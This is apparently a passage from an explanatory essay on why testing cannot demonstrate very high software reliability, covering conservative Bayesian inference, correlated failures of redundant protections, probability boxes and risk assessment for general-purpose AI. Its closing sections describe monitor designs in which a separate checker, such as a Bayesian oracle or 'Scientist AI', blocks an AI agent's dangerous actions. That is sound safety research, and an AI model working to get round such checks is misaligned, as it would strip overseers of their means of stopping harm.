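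Finding and repairing faults does not shorten the wait enough. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analyzed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If later repairs continued this trend, as they assumed, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

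The later faults take so long to appear because the frequent ones appear first. In test data from a military command system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, from 289 to 1,054, while the total test time rose almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364. They also mention data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

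Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing can show the same 10⁻⁹ in only 16 days. A shutdown system that rarely has to act may come close to this, but a flight controller that receives ten inputs a second does not. Checking whether each answer is right also often takes longer than producing it.

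Littlewood and Strigini express the limit as a prediction. Suppose an engineer knows nothing except that a system has run for n hours without failing. Starting from equally plausible rates and averaging e^(−λt) over the remaining uncertainty about λ, she gets a probability of

n / (n + t)

that it will run for another t hours. After 10,000 clean hours, the chance of another 10,000 is only one half. For even odds of surviving a billion hours, she needs a billion hours of testing.

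A good record on earlier projects supports only a modest claim about the next one. With no other knowledge, k successes in k projects give the next project a success probability of (k + 1)/(k + 2), so after ten successes the next project still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that an engineer who wants to claim very high reliability must already hold strong, well-founded beliefs before testing.

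### What prior evidence adds

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an engineer use such beliefs without inventing a complete prior. She states only the beliefs she can defend, considers every prior consistent with those beliefs, and reports the least favourable result.

Suppose inspections and proofs make her 90 percent sure that a program has no dangerous faults. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from a belief of this kind. Let p be that probability, and let q be the failure probability per use if the program does have a fault. After n clean uses, the chance of t more is

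[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(n+t)] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n]

The engineer doesn't know q, so she uses the value that makes this chance smallest. That value is intermediate, because a program with a very small q would survive the later uses anyway, and one with a large q would probably have failed the test. For t = 10n, it is about one failure in 4n uses. A program with that failure rate passes the test 78 percent of the time but survives the next 10n uses only 8 percent of the time. Even at this q, the formula gives a 92.7 percent chance of survival, compared with 9 percent for an engineer who has only the n clean uses.

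Most of the 92.7 percent comes from the prior. Before any testing, she could claim 90 percent for any number of future uses, because a program without faults never fails. If she starts at 99 percent, the same test brings her to 99.3 percent. In both cases, the test removes only a little more than a quarter of the remaining doubt.

The prior also shortens the test for a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. In the worst case, the 10 percent doubt lies just above that rate, and n clean hours give a confidence of

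0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1e^(−n/10⁸))

This reaches 95 percent at 7.5 × 10⁷ hours, a quarter of the original requirement but still about 8,500 years. An engineer who starts out 95 percent sure that there are no faults does not need to test, so her conclusion depends entirely on whether she can justify that starting confidence.

Conservative assessment can require much more evidence when prior beliefs are weaker. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares two assessors who want a 99 percent chance that the next 46 uses all succeed. The first treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible and needs 4,602 failure-free uses. The second divides the failure probabilities into three ranges, with boundaries at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. He gives each range the same probability as the first assessor does, but allows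 any distribution within it, and needs 46,861 failure-free uses. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that very high reliability often remains infeasible to demonstrate, and that the partial prior strongly influences the result.

More failure-free runs can lower confidence in a program if the outcomes may be correlated, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). Suppose an engineer is 90 percent sure that her program has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each run. She gives the other 10 percent to the possibility that it fails once in 1,000 runs on average, but in streaks so long that it passes 99.9 percent of test campaigns. A program of the first kind has only a 37 percent chance of completing 10,000 runs without failure, so after seeing that many failure-free runs, she should be only 77 percent sure that her program has the lower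 failure rate.

### Starting with a small fleet

The evidence available when a system enters service doesn't need to show that it will be safe for its whole life. Rushby and colleagues note that an aircraft type may make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights, while test pilots may complete only about 1,000 before certification. They suggest first claiming only that a small fleet will be safe for six months, then using that experience to support the next claim. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a similar approach to introducing new systems.

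In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, an SRI report (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10⁴ hours of testing may be enough for a first year with 10⁵ hours of operation, given strong prior confidence. By the formula above, a 90 percent prior leaves up to a 7.3 percent chance of failure in that first year, so a life-critical system would need a much stronger prior. Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss an objection from the safety engineer Philip Koopman, who rejects the approach when it relies only on accumulated driving and notes that it exposes the first users to more risk. They agree that early users face more risk but consider this ethical if the risk is tolerable from the start.

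Such a prior is hard to defend for a learned component. Engineers' confidence that conventional software has few faults comes from understanding its design, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider that understanding infeasible for neural networks. A network that misreads one image in 1,000 has faults, so p is zero.

The prior could instead be a belief that the failure rate is low. *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) found that conservative inference makes it feasible to argue that self-driving cars meet some reliability targets, but that other targets remain too high to verify. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to obtain such a prior. It estimates how often small changes to an input make a classifier err, and weights the results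 by how often each kind of input occurs in use. The estimate again depends on how well those weights represent real traffic.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone cannot give high confidence, and recommend trusting the network as little as possible, with simpler components checking its actions and taking over if necessary. This works well for a drone that must stay inside a fixed area, because conventional navigation can detect when it leaves. A car is harder to guard, because a component that checks for pedestrians has to recognise them, which usually requires another network.

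### Can we multiply the failure probabilities of two protections?

Suppose a car has two channels that can each stop it, and each fails once in 1,000 uses. The probability that both fail is

P(both) = P(first fails) × P(second fails | first fails)

If the failures are independent, the second factor is also one in 1,000, and both channels fail together once in a million uses. But the two separate failure rates do not determine the second factor. The channels could fail together anywhere from never, if the second always works when the first fails, to once in 1,000 uses, if the second always fails with the first.

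A shared bad input can cause the worst case, in which two programs always fail together. Suppose separate teams write two braking programs, both correct for the speed they receive, and both take it from the same speedometer. Each can tolerate a reading up to 3 m/s too low. If the speedometer's error is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 m/s, the reading is more than 3 m/s too low about once in 740 uses. Both programs then brake too late, so the joint failure rate is also one in 740, far higher than the one in about 550,000 found by multiplying their separate failure probabilities.

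Separate sensors can still find the same conditions difficult. Let f be each channel's failure probability in the current conditions, and suppose the channels fail independently once the conditions are fixed. Averaging over conditions gives

P(both) = average of f² = (average of f)² + variance of f

For example, suppose low sun affects 1 percent of uses, and each channel fails in 9 percent of those and in one in 10,000 of the others. Each channel then fails about once in 1,000 uses overall, but both fail together about once in 12,000 uses, 81 times as often as independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini give the same explanation for why separately written programs fail together. A failure in one suggests that the input is hard, which makes a failure in the other more likely.

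If the second channel uses radar, low sun may hardly affect it. The covariance between the two channels' failure probabilities then replaces the variance. It is small if the channels tend to fail in different conditions, and negative if one is most reliable where the other is least reliable.

Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs to test whether the versions failed independently. The versions failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, and failed together far more often than independence would allow. Such a test is infeasible for highly reliable systems. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10⁵ hours, so that independent versions would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If they actually fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a 100-year test has only about an 8 percent chance of observing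 a joint failure.

Measuring the second factor directly does not save any testing either. By the rule of three, showing that the second channel fails in at most one in 1,000 of the first channel's failures requires observing 3,000 first-channel failures. If the first channel fails once per 1,000 uses, that takes 3 million uses, the same number needed to test the pair as a unit. Engineers can save time only if they can deliberately produce realistic failures of the first channel.

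### Probability boxes

An engineer who knows only a range for some quantity can use a probability box, or p-box, to carry that range through a calculation. A distribution's cumulative curve gives the probability that the quantity is at or below each value. A p-box consists of a lower and an upper cumulative curve, and allows every distribution whose curve lies between them.

Suppose the car's speedometer has an unmeasured fixed offset, which its specification limits to 0.5 m/s in either direction. When the display shows 10 m/s, the true speed follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m/s and a mean somewhere between 9.5 and 10.5 m/s. If θ is exactly 2, the probability of needing more than 25 metres is between 0.13 and 2.3 percent. The engineer can get a single figure of 0.8 percent by treating all offsets within the limits as equally probable, but she has no evidence for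 that assumption.

A p-box can also leave the dependence between two quantities unspecified. If each of two protections fails between 0.5 and 2 times in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is between 0.25 and 4 in a million. Without any assumption about dependence, that probability can be anywhere from zero to 2,000 in a million.

Such a range may be too wide to support a decision. If the limit is 10 in a million, the second range is consistent with both a very safe system and an unacceptable one. Repeated calculations can also make a range wider than necessary, as can happen in interval arithmetic when the same input appears twice.

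I find the objection less damaging than it sounds, 

because a range that straddles the limit at least identifies what to measure. In this case, the engineer has to show that the second protection catches at least 99.5 percent of the first one's failures. By the rule of three, 600 failures of the first without a miss by the second would be enough. If she can't collect them, choosing independence because it gives an answer would only hide the problem. But somebody still has to decide whether to use the system, and the p-box does not make that decision.

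### Risk assessment for general-purpose AI

A general-purpose model has no fixed task, so there is no obvious list of failures to count and no typical hour of use to sample. The potential harms may also be much larger. Bloomfield and Rushby speculate that existential risks might call for a limit of about 10⁻¹². If that were a rate per hour, the rule of three would require about 340 million years of operation without a single failure.

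*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method used by nuclear and aerospace engineers. In a nuclear plant, analysts trace the sequences of events that could damage the core and combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. But a neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in a way that nobody anticipated.

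Their version therefore begins with aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access. Assessors trace how each aspect could lead to harm in society, and estimate the likelihood and severity of each path. They use test results where these exist and expert judgement elsewhere, and record their assumptions. Because there is little historical data, they choose broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of exact probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues compare this to probability bounds analysis, the family of methods that includes p-boxes. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

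The probability range widens quickly with each step on a path to harm. If harm requires three steps, and experts put each step's probability, given the steps before it, between 1 and 10 percent, the probability of harm is between one in a million and one in 1,000. The estimated total also leaves out any path the experts overlook, however dangerous it is.

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that intensive and expensive analyses supporting very small accident probabilities often turn out to be wrong, without anyone acting in bad faith. Expert estimates for a new technology are unlikely to be more reliable. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that no current method can guarantee safety. Their framework seems most useful for comparing risks and exposing assumptions that others can dispute.

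### Bounding harm over plausible hypotheses

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) proposes a different approach, in which a separate program checks each action before an AI system takes it. The program would compute the probability of harm under many hypotheses about how the world works, and would block the action if that probability is too high under any plausible hypothesis.

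| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| C | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

The ordinary predictive probability of harm is the sum of the products, 0.68 percent, which is far too low if C is true. For independent data, the proposal takes the hypothesis with the largest product, here C, and uses its probability of harm, 50 percent, as the bound. This bound is valid once the true hypothesis has the highest posterior. C then has at least as large a product as the true hypothesis and no larger a posterior, so its probability of harm must be at least as high. With enough independent data, the true hypothesis will have the highest posterior, but an engineer cannot tell from the theorem when that has happened.

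For data that depend on each other, the argument uses a limit on how far the true hypothesis's posterior can fall. If the data come from the true hypothesis, the expected value of 1/posterior for that hypothesis never rises above its initial value of 1/prior. The probability that the posterior ever drops below δ times the prior is therefore at most δ. With a prior of 10 percent and δ = 5 percent, the true hypothesis stays at or above 0.5 percent with a probability of at least 95 percent. The engineer can ignore hypotheses below that level and use the highest probability of harm among the rest as the bound. C has a posterior of 1 percent, so the bound is still 50 percent. If new data reduced C's posterior to 0.3 percent, the bound would fall to 1 percent.

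Both arguments assume that the true hypothesis is on the list, that the program can compute the posterior, and that someone has defined harm correctly. All three assumptions are hard to satisfy. The first fails when the model is misspecified, and computing the posterior is already infeasible for the parameters of a single large network. The bound belongs to a wider research programme called "Guaranteed Safe AI", whose proposals Bloomfield and Rushby consider speculative.

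In 2025, Bengio and colleagues used the idea in their design for a "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that would estimate the risk of other systems' actions and block dangerous ones. The bound itself may fail with probability δ, so to support a claimed failure probability of one in a billion, δ must be no larger than that. If the true hypothesis has a prior of 10 percent, the system must then keep every hypothesis with a posterior above one in 10 billion and block the action if any of them predicts disaster.
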